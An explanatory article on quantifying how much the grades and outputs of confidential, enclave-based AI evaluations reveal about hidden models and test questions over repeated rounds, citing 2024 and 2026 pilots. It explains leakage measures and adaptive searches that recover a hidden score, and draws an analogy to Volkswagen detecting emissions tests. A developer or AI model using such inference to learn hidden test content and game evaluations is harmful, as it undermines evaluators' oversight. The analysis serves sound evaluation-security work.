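# Measuring how much released AI evaluation results give away over repeated rounds

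## What a confidential evaluation releases and what it can give away

A confidential AI evaluation tests a model without revealing the model's internals to the evaluator or the test questions to the developer. The model and the questions go into a sealed computer, which puts the questions to the model and releases a result, sometimes only a grade. The grade depends on both the model and the questions, so anyone who sees it can infer a little about each. A single grade may reveal almost nothing, but developers test a model repeatedly and then replace it with a new version, and an observer can combine the grades. Mathematics and experiments are both needed to work out how much someone could learn this way, and whether two parties who distrust each other could agree on a limit.

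### Why each side has something to hide

*Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what each party to an outside evaluation has reason to keep private. For developers, this includes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and *Position* puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial systems at tens of millions of dollars. Developers also guard the model's architecture, their training methods and their data, since a competitor could use any of these to build a better model for less money. They also have reason to hide how their safeguards work, because someone who knows this has a better chance of getting around them.

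The evaluator has fewer things to keep secret. If test questions get into a model's training data, a high score may only show that the model has memorised the answers. In fields such as cybersecurity, the questions may also contain dangerous information. Evaluators also have reason to hide their methods and metrics. Bucknall and colleagues compare the case of Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised an official emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. Volkswagen could do this because it knew the test conditions in detail. A developer that learns which topics a hidden test favours, or where the pass mark lies, likewise gains useful information even if it hasn't seen the questions.

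For years, an outside evaluation required either the evaluator to expose its questions or the developer to expose its model's weights. Most outside evaluators send their questions to the developer's servers, which receive them in plain text, and rely on the developer's promise not to keep them. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, did not trust this arrangement enough to use their fully private puzzles, so they tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

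### What a secure enclave protects

One solution is a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated computing environment that runs agreed code on data its operator cannot read, and that can prove which code it ran. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so the cloud company that owns the machine sees only scrambled data. To prove which code is running, a process called remote attestation, the chip computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of all the software it has loaded. It then signs the fingerprint with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into that chip. Each party compares the fingerprint with the one it expects for the code it approved, and sends its data only if the two match.

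All of this assumes that the parties can read the code they approve. In an AI evaluation, the developer and the evaluator may not want to show each other their code, because the code for running the model and the code for grading the answers can both contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided those parts call only operations from an agreed list. The list contains basic arithmetic found in any machine-learning library and nothing that can reach the network. The evaluator can then approve code it cannot fully read, knowing that the hidden lines cannot send the questions out. Once both sides have approved, the enclave runs the code and delivers the result to the party or parties they named beforehand.

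The classic illustration is the millionaires' problem. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither wants to disclose a bank balance. They send their balances to an enclave, which outputs the name of the richer one, deletes everything and shuts down. Neither balance leaves the enclave. But suppose one has five million and the enclave outputs the other's name. She now knows that he has more than five million, even though nobody broke the encryption and the code did exactly what both had approved. If she adds two million to her account and persuades him to run the comparison again, she will also learn whether he has more than seven million.

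An AI evaluation has the same structure. Encryption, attestation and the list of permitted operations all block ways that data might leave the enclave without permission. The result leaves with permission, and the enclave offers no guarantee about what recipients can infer from it.

Descriptions of the technology can blur the difference between what the computer transmits and what people can infer from it. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) describe a workflow in which a researcher receives answers to approved questions "without learning anything else about the model owner's proprietary systems". That is a fair account of what the computer transmits, but the researcher can also learn whatever follows from the answers. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose a tighter design, in which the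 audit code outputs one aggregated result. They then publish that result in a public log, with proof of how the enclave produced it. Releasing a single figure reduces what any reader can infer, but the log lets anyone read it. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge a related gap, that later users of the audited model might extract parts of it through their prompts, but they do not estimate what the audit result itself reveals.

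### Two pilots

The idea had its first practical trial in 2024, when OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2 stood in for one of Anthropic's private models and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a dataset of biology questions and answers, stood in for the institute's confidential test. Both were already public. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor in Microsoft's Azure cloud. With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of machine time.

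Only the researcher who had started the run received the results, but each side already knew a good deal about the other's asset. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, and according to Beers and Toner, Anthropic had access to the code that fed the questions to the model. The trial was meant to find out whether two organisations could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement, so this prior knowledge didn't matter for that purpose. But because the assets were public, the pilot could not show what a result gives away. The OpenMined team warned that in larger systems, the timing of messages between processors in a cluster could leak proprietary information about a model.

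A pilot with real secrets followed two years later. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Google DeepMind had let outside parties test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap proprietary model, in this way. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, ran the first evaluation. It took its questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark maintained by the industry body MLCommons, using a reserve set that no model had ever processed. The questions covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts, which tried to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined supplied the submission and approval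 software, and the enclave ran on an H100 in Google's cloud.

The published accounts differ on what the evaluator received. The diagram in Trask and colleagues' report on the 2026 pilot shows the enclave sending "aggregate metrics" to the evaluator, but in their description of the experiment, AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and its staff evaluated them. So the evaluator received the answers themselves, a far larger release than a set of averages. A grade takes one of a handful of values, whereas a few hundred written answers can show what a model knows about a pathogen and at what point its safeguards fail.

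Here the difference probably did Google little harm, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had been on general sale since July 2025 and anyone with an account could already question it and read the replies. With an unreleased model, or a version with its safeguards removed for testing, the same arrangement would give the evaluator a great deal that it could not get elsewhere.

Google also received information from the evaluation. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. But according to MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI afterwards gave Google a confidential report containing qualitative findings and small-scale figures. Nobody published a score. How much the report reveals about the reserve questions depends on what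 its writers chose to include. A hypothetical sentence such as "the model was weaker on questions about precursor chemicals" would reveal to Google that the test contains such questions. It is also harder to control what prose gives away than what a grade gives away, because nobody can list in advance every report that AVERI might have sent.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge the pilot's technical limitations. Some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluator had to trust Google more than the ideal design requires. These limitations concern whether the enclave keeps its contents from leaking. The paper sets no numeric limit on how much the agreed results may reveal. The parties choose who receives the result, and the procedure includes no further step.

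### Two secrets and the people who might learn them

"Leakage" is vague unless we specify what leaks and to whom. A secret here is something a party wants to keep hidden, treated as an unknown with many possible values. A confidential evaluation involves two kinds of secret. A model-side secret is a fact about the model, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network without human help. A test-side secret is a fact about the questions, such as the correct answer to question 40 or the share of the biology questions that deal with viruses. The full weights and the full text of the test are also secrets, but nobody is likely to reconstruct either from a few grades. The realistic worry is about smaller facts that somebody could use for profit or advantage.

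A grade can expose secrets about the model or the questions, depending on what its recipient already knows. The evaluator wrote the questions, so it can learn only about the model from a surprising grade. The developer knows its own model thoroughly, so it learns about the questions from the same grade. A rival company knows neither, but it would care mostly about the model, because knowing whether a competitor's new version is now better in some field is commercially valuable, and a published grade might show that.

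A precaution that protects one secret may therefore do nothing to protect the other. If the enclave sends its grades only to the evaluator, the questions are safe from the developer, but the evaluator can still learn as much about the model as before. In the 2026 pilot, the answers AVERI read could reveal something about the model-side secret and the report Google received could reveal something about the test-side secret, so limiting one would not have reduced what the other could reveal.

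How much an observer learns also depends on their prior, the probabilities they give to the possible values of the secret before seeing anything. A rival who is already 99 percent sure that a model is weak at biology learns little from a grade that confirms it, while a rival with no idea either way learns much more from the same grade.

The release is everything the recipient observes from one evaluation, including the grade, any refusal to grade, any delay and any error message. For example, if the enclave stops with an error whenever the model's answer exceeds some length, the developer learns from the error that one of the hidden questions drew a very long answer, even though the message wasn't meant to report a result. A round is one evaluation followed by one release.

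### A running example

The measurements and experiments that follow use one invented example. A developer submits a model to an enclave, where an evaluator has placed a fixed set of hidden questions in three hazard areas: cyber (attacks on computer systems), biology (help with making dangerous organisms) and autonomy (carrying out long tasks without human supervision). The enclave gives the model a whole-number grade in each area, from 1 for the least hazard to 4 for the most. A release might read "cyber 3, biology 2, autonomy 1". MLCommons publishes results in a similar format for the models it tests with AILuminate, with an overall safety grade and a separate grade for each hazard.

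The developer keeps improving its model and brings each new version back to the enclave, for twelve rounds in all. Each round has one release of three numerical grades, which goes to the developer and the evaluator and, in some variants, to a rival. To keep the case simple, every run finishes and the grades always arrive at the same hour, so the release consists only of the three grades and nobody can learn anything from timing or error messages.

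The questions stay the same over the twelve rounds, so every release the developer receives bears on the same secret. The developer can also look at the earlier grades before deciding what to submit next. The evaluator's releases are about the model's abilities, which can change with each version. Version 7 is a new model with a new secret, but it probably shares most of its design and training with version 6, so a grade for one is also evidence about the other.

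## Measuring the leakage of one released result

Knowing how much a single round can give away helps in adding up twelve. Computer security researchers have long studied such problems, because many ordinary programs have to reveal something about the data they protect. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), gives the examples of an election, which has to publish a tally of secret votes, and a password checker, which has to reject a wrong guess and so reveals that the guess is not the password.

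*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) cites a survey that sorts more than eighty leakage measures. In Smith's measure, the observer gets one guess at the secret, and leakage is how much the release improves the chance that the guess is right.

### From a table to a number of bits

A channel is a table with one row for each possible value of the secret and one column for each possible release. Each cell holds the probability of that release given that value of the secret, so every row adds up to 1. In the table below, the secret is a model's true ability in cyberattacks and the release is its grade. The same ability can lead to different grades because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. The numbers come from an abstract example in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis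 and colleagues, 2014), with the rows and columns relabelled as abilities and grades.

| True ability | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middling | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Strong | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| *Largest entry in the column* | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Suppose an observer considers the three abilities equally likely. Without seeing a grade, their best guess is right one time in three. This is the vulnerability of the secret, which is simply the largest probability in the prior:

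V(before) = the largest P(x) over all secrets x

Once the grade arrives, the observer should guess "weak" after a 1 and "strong" after anything higher. The model is weak and gets a 1 in 1/3 of all cases. It is strong and gets a 2 in 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 of cases, strong with a 3 in 1/12, and strong with a 4 in another 1/12. Those are the cases in which the guess is right, and they add up to 2/3. In general:

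V(after) = the sum, over all releases y, of the largest P(x) × P(y given x)

Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two:

leakage = log2 ( V(after) / V(before) )

Here the ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/3, so the grade doubles the observer's chance of guessing the secret and leaks 1 bit. A leak of 2 bits would multiply the chance by four, and a leak of 10 bits by 1,024. The name comes from min-entropy, which is log2(1/V) and measures how hard a secret is to guess. In this example it falls from 1.58 bits to 0.58. As Smith (2011) points out in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy*, vulnerability is one minus the Bayes risk, which is the statistical term for the chance that the best available guess is wrong.

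The 2/3 is an average over the possible grades. After a 4, the observer is certain that the model is strong, but a 4 appears only one time in twelve. After a 1, which appears half the time, the observer is two-thirds sure that the model is weak. Anyone who cannot tolerate even a rare full disclosure needs a stricter measure. Issa and colleagues state that their own version assumes a designer who accepts small risks.

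In the table, grades of 2 and 3 leave the observer with the same beliefs, 60 percent strong and 40 percent middling. Merging them into one grade would therefore not reduce the leakage, even though it would leave three possible grades instead of four.

If the observer instead starts 90 percent sure that the model is weak and splits the remaining 10 percent evenly among the other possibilities, the chance of a correct guess rises only from 0.90 to 0.95. The channel is unchanged, but the leakage is now about 0.08 bits.

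### Why Shannon entropy is a poor guide

When Smith wrote, most researchers measured leakage with Shannon entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a value with the most efficient code. The mutual information between a release and a secret is the average amount by which the release reduces the secret's entropy. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of course slides on Smith's argument, proposes two sanity checks for any measure of leakage. The measure should be zero when the release has nothing to do with the secret, and otherwise its size should match the real significance for security. Mutual information passes the first check but fails the second.

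Smith shows the failure with two short programs. The secret is a 32-bit number, which has about 4.3 billion equally likely values. Program A releases the whole number if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise releases "1". Program B always releases only the number's last five binary digits.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 4.17 bits | 5 bits |
| Entropy left over | 27.83 bits | 27 bits |
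| Chance of a correct guess afterwards | just over 1 in 8 | 1 in 134,217,728 |
| Min-entropy leakage | about 29 bits | 5 bits |

By mutual information, program B leaks slightly more than program A. But program A reveals the whole secret one time in eight, while program B leaves the observer almost no chance of guessing it. For a program without randomness, mutual information equals the entropy of the output. Program A outputs "1" seven times out of eight, which contributes 0.17 bits, and a full 32-bit number one time in eight, which contributes 32/8 = 4 bits, for a total of 4.17. Because mutual information is an average, it can be modest even when a program occasionally reveals everything. An enclave that normally released nothing, but printed the entire hidden test on one run in eight, would look similarly harmless.

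The same weakness appears without any program. A secret might take one particular value half the time and otherwise be spread evenly over a large number of other values. Increasing that number can make the secret's Shannon entropy as large as we like, but anyone who guesses the common value will still be right half the time.

Researchers had tried to connect entropy to the chance of a correct guess through Fano's inequality, which gives a lower bound on the probability of a wrong guess. For program B, it guarantees only that the observer will be wrong at least 81 percent of the time, while the true figure is above 99.999999 percent. Nobody can tighten the inequality much in general, because its bound is already close to the true error rate for programs like A.

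Min-entropy leakage rightly ranks program A far above program B, but Smith acknowledges that it also loses information. A third program, which always releases everything except the last three binary digits, leaks 29 bits, as program A does, but its observer always has a one-in-eight chance of guessing the secret on the first try. If the observer may guess several times, the third program is more dangerous, since eight guesses are enough. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, program A may be worse, because its observer knows when they have the answer and can choose not to guess otherwise.

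### The worst case over all priors

A leakage figure that depends on the prior is awkward when the developer and evaluator distrust each other. The developer doesn't know what the evaluator already believes about the model, and neither knows what a rival believes. Min-capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest min-entropy leakage the channel can cause under any prior.

It turns out to be easy to calculate. Take any prior and let V be the probability of its most likely value. In each column of the table, the observer's best product P(x) × P(y given x) cannot exceed V times the largest entry in that column. Adding up the columns, the chance of a correct guess after the release cannot exceed V times the sum of the column maxima. The ratio of the two chances is therefore never more than that sum, whatever the prior was. When all values are equally likely, every P(x) equals V and the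 ratio reaches the sum exactly. So:

min-capacity = log2 ( the sum, over all releases y, of the largest P(y given x) )

In the table of abilities and grades, the column maxima are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. They add up to 2, so the min-capacity is 1 bit. The grade already leaks this much to an observer with an even prior, and no other prior could make it leak more.

Without randomness, the sum of the maxima is the number of possible releases. Each value of the secret always produces the same release, so the table contains only zeros and ones, and the column for every release that can occur has a maximum of 1. This gives the result Smith proved for equally likely secrets, that the leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible releases.

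In the running example, one grade from 1 to 4 has four possible values and a min-capacity of 2 bits. Three such grades have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations and a min-capacity of 6 bits. The practical importance of these capacities depends on how hard the secret was to guess beforehand.

| Chance of a correct guess before | At most, after one grade (2 bits) | At most, after three grades (6 bits) |
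|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | certain | certain |
| 1 in 10 | 40% | certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 6.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0004% | 0.0064% |

A 6-bit limit on leakage therefore protects the full text of a hidden question well, because nobody could guess that text to start with. It doesn't guarantee any protection for the answer to a yes/no question about the model, because that answer contains at most 1 bit. These figures are upper limits, and an actual release may leak much less. They also assume an observer who can work out everything that follows from the release, however much computing that takes.

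The same count applies to other kinds of result. Smith considers an election in which six voters each choose between two candidates at random. There are 64 possible patterns of votes and seven possible tallies, so publishing the tally raises the chance of guessing all six votes from 1/64 to 7/64. A six-question test that releases only the number of correct answers works the same way. With 100 questions, the score has 101 possible values and leaks 6.66 bits, slightly more than the three grades.

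If the enclave could also return an error message instead of its grades, there would be 65 possible releases and the ceiling would rise slightly, to 6.02 bits. The ceiling is much higher for written answers. A single 100-word answer, drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, has a ceiling of nearly 1,000 bits. The true leakage must be lower, because most of those strings of words are nonsense that no model would write, but counting possible answers gives no useful limit for a release like the one AVERI's staff read in the 2026 pilot.

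Randomness brings the ceiling down. Consider a test that passes or fails a model and gets it wrong 10 percent of the time.

| True ability | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dangerous | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The column maxima are both 0.9, so they sum to 1.8 and the leakage is log2(1.8), or about 0.85 bits. An observer who started with even odds now guesses correctly 90 percent of the time. A perfectly accurate test would have leaked one full bit.

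Shannon's theory also has a worst case, the Shannon capacity, which is the largest mutual information under any prior. For channels without randomness it equals min-capacity, so the 2 bits and 6 bits above are the same under either theory. For the inaccurate test, however, Shannon capacity is only about 0.53 bits. As Issa and colleagues explain, Shannon capacity relates to messages that a receiver could reconstruct almost without error, whereas someone guessing a secret also benefits from unreliable hints. At an error rate of 40 percent, the min-capacity is 0.26 bits and the Shannon capacity is 0.03, a ratio of about nine. This ratio grows without limit as the error rate approaches 50 percent, so multiplying Shannon capacity by a fixed factor would not make it safe to use.

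Nobody could write down the full table for a real evaluation, because its rows would have to cover every set of questions the evaluator might have chosen. Estimating the leakage from trial runs is also unpromising, since Issa and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows without limit as the rarest value of the secret becomes rarer. But no entry in the table can be larger than 1, so the leakage is at most the logarithm of the number of possible releases, even when grading involves chance. To use this limit, the two parties only need to agree on a complete list of what the enclave can output. They can check that list against the code they approve, without telling each other anything about the model or the questions.

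### Observers who want something other than the exact secret

Some observers have looser goals than guessing the secret exactly in one try. A developer might be content to know roughly how many of the hidden biology questions concern viruses, and a rival might care only about whether a model is strong. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced gain functions to cover such cases. A gain function g(w, x) gives the observer's gain from guessing w when the secret is x. For example, a guess at the number of virus questions could score 1 if it is within ten of the truth and 0 otherwise. Other gain functions reward guessing part of the secret, or guessing it within a set number of tries.

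As before, the observer first picks the guess with the highest expected gain under the prior, then the best guess for each possible release. The leakage is the logarithm of the expected gain with the release divided by the expected gain without it. Ordinary min-entropy leakage is the special case in which a correct guess earns 1 and a wrong guess earns 0.

An imperfect cancer test from Alvim and colleagues' 2014 paper shows why the choice of gain function matters. The test detects 90 percent of cancers and gives a false alarm for 7 percent of healthy people. One person in 125 (0.8 percent) has cancer, and a positive result raises that probability to about 9.4 percent. The best single guess is still "no cancer", so the min-entropy leakage is exactly zero, even though most patients would consider a positive result informative.

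Now suppose a correct guess of "cancer" earns 1 and a correct guess of "no cancer" earns 1/124. Before the test, both guesses have an expected gain of 1/125. After it, the best strategy is to follow the test result, which raises the expected gain by a factor of 1.83, so the leakage is log2(1.83), or 0.87 bits. This equals the test's min-capacity, because its column maxima, 0.90 and 0.93, add up to 1.83. Alvim and colleagues prove that for any prior that gives every possibility a nonzero probability, some gain function makes the leakage equal the min-capacity.

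A rival who is almost sure that a competitor's model is harmless is in the same position as the patient. A grade of 4 in cyber might not change the rival's best guess. If it doesn't, a measure based on that guess and the rival's prior would record no leak, even though the grade could still be worth paying for.

Min-capacity is an upper bound on the leakage for every prior and every gain function whose values are never negative. This result, later named the Miracle Theorem, is from the 2012 paper. The proof resembles the earlier one. Because no gain is negative, replacing every probability in a release's column with the largest one in that column cannot reduce the expected gain. Each column then contributes its maximum times the observer's expected gain before the release, and adding up the columns gives the bound. In the running example, three grades cannot multiply an observer's expected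 gain by more than 64, whatever the observer hopes to learn, as long as no guess can result in a loss.

The condition about negative gains excludes some realistic observers. Suppose a rival gains 1 for a correct guess, loses 4 for a wrong one, and gains 0 by not guessing. With even odds, guessing has a negative expected gain, so the rival abstains. After the pass/fail test with 10 percent error, a guess has an expected gain of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The rival's expected gain has risen from 0 to 0.5, so the ratio is infinite, although the release had a min-capacity of only 0.85 bits.

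The observer's prior may also be wrong. Hamadou, Sassone and Palamidessi, in *Reconciling Belief and Vulnerability in Information Flow*, give the example of a secret number between 0 and 3 that the observer wrongly believes is even. If the number is 1 and an accurate release narrows it down to "0 or 1", the observer concludes that it must be 0. Other releases can expose the mistake and let the observer correct it. The observer's chance of success may then rise from zero, which is a larger proportional increase than any number of bits can express. But a mistaken observer cannot do better on average than someone who sees the same release and starts from the true probabilities, so the bound on the well-informed observer's final chance still applies to both.

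### Maximal leakage

Issa and colleagues reached the same formula from a different starting point: system designers who do not know what an observer wants to learn. One of their examples is SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, which sends each keystroke over the network as soon as the user types it. An eavesdropper can measure the gaps between keystrokes and use them to narrow down a password. Nobody could calculate the password exactly from the gaps, and the designer does not know how people's passwords relate to their typing rhythm.

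They therefore let the observer try to guess any fact U related to the secret X, whether by a fixed rule or only by chance. U must have separate, countable values, as a password or an identity does, and the release must depend on U only through X. For each such U, they divide the chance of guessing it correctly after the release by the chance before. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest such ratio.

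Maximal leakage can be computed even though there are infinitely many candidates for U. It is again the logarithm of the sum of the column maxima, leaving out any rows that the observer has already ruled out. If the observer has ruled out nothing, maximal leakage equals min-capacity.

No choice of U can exceed the formula's value, because U affects the release only through X. The probability that a particular value of U and a particular release both occur is therefore at most the probability of that value times the largest entry in the release's column. Adding up over the releases gives the bound. Some U always reaches the bound, and the cancer test illustrates how to construct it. Suppose the healthy people are divided into 124 equally large groups and the people with cancer form one more, so that each of the 125 groups has probability 1/125. If U is the patient's group, the best guess before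 the test is right with probability 1/125. After the test, the observer guesses "cancer" if the result is positive and any healthy group if it is negative, and is right with probability 1.83/125. Issa and colleagues call this construction "shattering", and it works for any prior.

In the running example, let X be the complete set of hidden questions. U could be the answer to question 40, the share of questions about viruses, or the name of the employee who wrote most of the questions. As long as the grades depend on such facts only through the questions, seeing the three grades multiplies the chance of guessing any one fact by at most 64. The evaluator does not need to list the facts in advance. The same holds on the model side, where U could be a fact about a future version that shares the model's training.

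The formula also holds when the observer may choose which fact to guess after seeing the release, settle for a near miss, make several guesses, or value some correct guesses more than others. Issa and colleagues prove that none of these changes raises the maximum. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) later placed maximal leakage within a wider family of measures, which apply a gain function to the probability of a correct guess.

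They also show that processing a release cannot increase its maximal leakage. If the evaluator receives three grades and writes a fifty-page commentary using only those grades, the commentary leaks at most 6 bits about the model. This limit is not guaranteed if the writer also draws on other confidential material. AVERI was in this situation when it wrote its report for Google, since its staff had read the questions and the model's answers.

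### Equal bits, unequal harm

The main objection to all of these figures is that a ratio doesn't show how serious a leak is. Alvim and colleagues give the example of a system that stores a ten-bit password for each of 1,000 users, with all 1,024 possible values equally likely. The system picks one user at random and publishes that user's name and password.

How much a leak helps the observer depends on what they want. Suppose they want the complete list of passwords. Their chance of guessing it has risen from 2^−10,000 to 2^−9,990, a factor of 1,024, so the leakage is 10 bits, but they still have almost no chance of succeeding. Now suppose any one user's password will do, perhaps because a single account is enough to get into the network. Their chance has risen from 1 in 1,024 to 1. The factor is the same, so the leakage is again 10 bits, but they are now certain to succeed.

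Additive leakage separates the two cases by using the difference in place of the ratio:

additive leakage = expected gain after − expected gain before

The difference is less than 2^−9,990 for the complete list, which is negligible in practice. For a single account, it is about 0.999, close to its maximum.

The additive figure can also mislead. An increase from 0.000001 to 0.300001 and an increase from 0.4 to 0.7 both count as 0.3, though Alvim and colleagues regard the first as far more significant. They suggest, as a rough rule, that a leak matters only if both the ratio and the difference are large. For an evaluation, this would mean checking the harm of a release as well as counting its bits.

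One advantage of additive leakage is that it can be measured in money. Take the pass/fail test with 10 percent error and a rival who begins with even odds. If a correct guess about the competitor's model is worth $10 million, the release raises the rival's expected gain from $5 million to $9 million, an increase of $4 million. If a correct guess is worth $10,000, the increase is $4,000. Both releases leak 0.85 bits, but a rival who had to pay $1 million for the result would do so only in the first case. Additive leakage is also finite for the rival who loses 4 by guessing wrongly. It is 0.5, whereas the ratio was infinite.

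The drawback of additive leakage is that somebody has to say what each guess is worth. Multiplying all the gains by ten multiplies the additive leakage by ten but leaves the number of bits unchanged. A developer and an evaluator who distrust each other may find it hard to agree on these values, and the developer might not want to disclose how much a particular secret is worth. Measuring leakage in bits does not require them to agree on the values. Issa and colleagues add that ratios suit secrets that are hard to guess, such as passwords, because any difference in probability would look tiny.

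Additive leakage is also harder to bound when the prior is unknown. Alvim and colleagues prove that deciding whether the worst-case additive leakage exceeds a given threshold is NP-complete even for plain guessing, so there is probably no efficient method for large tables. If the prior is known but the observer's goal is not, the calculation is fast, provided that the parties cap how much the gain from a single guess can vary.

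For a given secret, prior and gain function, both forms rank release formats in the same order, because both increase with the expected gain after the release. Either form would therefore lead to the same choice between three grades and a single pass/fail mark. The choice of form matters only when comparing leaks about different secrets or deciding how much leakage is too much.

A count of bits also limits the difference. Issa and colleagues show that a release with a maximal leakage of b bits cannot raise the chance of guessing any fact by more than 1 − 2^−b. For one grade, the limit is 75 percentage points, which is reached when four equally likely values produce four different grades. For three grades, it is 98.4 points, which is hardly a limit. The limit is much lower if the parties also know that a secret is hard to guess. If the observer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a fact before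 the release, all three grades together can raise that chance by at most 6.3 points.

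## How leakage accumulates over repeated tests of one model

One round of the running example releases three grades and leaks at most 6 bits. Twelve rounds leak at most twelve times as much, or 72 bits, whatever the developer does between rounds, but the true total is often far lower. If the developer submits the same model twelve times, the twelve releases may leak no more than one would. The total depends on who can change the test between rounds and on how much chance affects the grades. To keep these effects separate, we assume for now that the secret stays the same, although in practice each new version of a model changes the model-side secret.

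### Why the ceilings add up

Suppose that a first release y leaks at most k bits about a secret x, and that a second release z leaks at most k bits whatever y turned out to be. The observer now holds the pair (y, z). For a given secret, the probability of that pair is P(y given x) × P(z given x and y). The min-capacity of the pair comes, as before, from taking the largest probability in each column and adding up the columns. The largest value of a product is never more than the product of the largest values of its factors, so:

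sum over all pairs of the largest P(y, z given x) ≤ sum over all y of [ the largest P(y given x) × S(y) ]

S(y) = sum over all z of the largest P(z given x and y)

S(y) is at most 2^k for every y, because the second release leaks at most k bits whatever the first release was. The largest values of P(y given x) over x, added up over all y, also come to at most 2^k. The whole sum is therefore at most 2^k × 2^k, which corresponds to 2k bits. By the same argument, a third release adds at most k more bits, and n releases leak at most nk bits.

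*Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (Esposito, Gastpar and Issa, 2019) gives a chain rule, under which two releases together leak at most the maximal leakage of the first plus the conditional leakage of the second, taken in the worst case over every possible first release. The rule was meant for a different problem, in which a scientist analyses the same data repeatedly and chooses each analysis based on the last. Because every result leaks something about the data, the scientist can end up with findings that hold only for that data set.

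The proof doesn't require the second test to be fixed in advance. The developer may use the first grades to design its next submission, so the table for the second round may depend on the first release. The bound still holds if every table the developer could bring about has a ceiling of k bits. With 64 possible releases, every table has a ceiling of 6 bits, so the parties don't need to predict what the developer will do. By the Miracle Theorem, which *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) also uses, the total also applies to observers with other goals, provided their gains are never negative.

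Even a small limit on leakage per round lets an observer's chance of guessing correctly grow quickly over repeated rounds. If an observer starts with a one-in-a-million chance of guessing some fact about the hidden questions, one round can raise that chance to at most 0.0064 percent, two rounds to 0.41 percent, and three to 26 percent. After four rounds, the limit no longer rules out certainty.

The rule needs the words "whatever came before" because a release can reveal more to someone who has seen earlier ones. Suppose an enclave compares two models, tosses a coin to decide which to call A and which to call B, and announces that A did better. A month later it publishes the result of the coin toss. Neither release alone reveals which model is better, but the two together do. The second release therefore leaks zero bits to someone who missed the first and 1 bit to someone who kept it. Counting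 possible outputs covers both cases, because the coin toss has two possible results and so can leak at most 1 bit to any observer.

Parties who calculate leakage for one particular observer and add up the results can also get too low a total. Consider the pass/fail test that errs 10 percent of the time, and a rival who is 95 percent sure that a model is safe. After a single "fail", "safe" is still the better guess, so one run leaks nothing to this rival. But a dangerous model produces two fails in a row in 4.05 percent of all cases and a safe one in 0.95 percent, so after two fails the rival should guess "dangerous". Over two runs, the chance of a correct guess rises from 95 to 98.1 percent, a leak of about 0.05 bits, even though each run alone leaks zero. Parties can safely add up the ceilings instead.

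### Searching for an exact score

An observer who can adapt the test may come close to the additive limit. Suppose the enclave holds a model's score on a fixed test, a whole number from 0 to 100, and releases only whether the score reaches a pass mark. The evaluator chooses a new pass mark each round. If the true score is 62, the rounds might go as follows.

| Round | Pass mark | Release | Scores still possible |
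|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | pass | 51–100 |
| 2 | 76 | fail | 51–75 |
| 3 | 64 | fail | 51–63 |
| 4 | 58 | pass | 58–63 |
| 5 | 61 | pass | 61–63 |
| 6 | 63 | fail | 61–62 |
| 7 | 62 | pass | 62 |

Each answer cuts the remaining possibilities roughly in half, from 101 to at most 51, 26, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1, so seven answers are enough to identify any score. The first six leak about one bit each, and the seventh brings the total to log2(101), or 6.66 bits, which is all the information in the score. A developer who agreed to pass/fail results to hide the exact score would therefore hide it for at most seven rounds.

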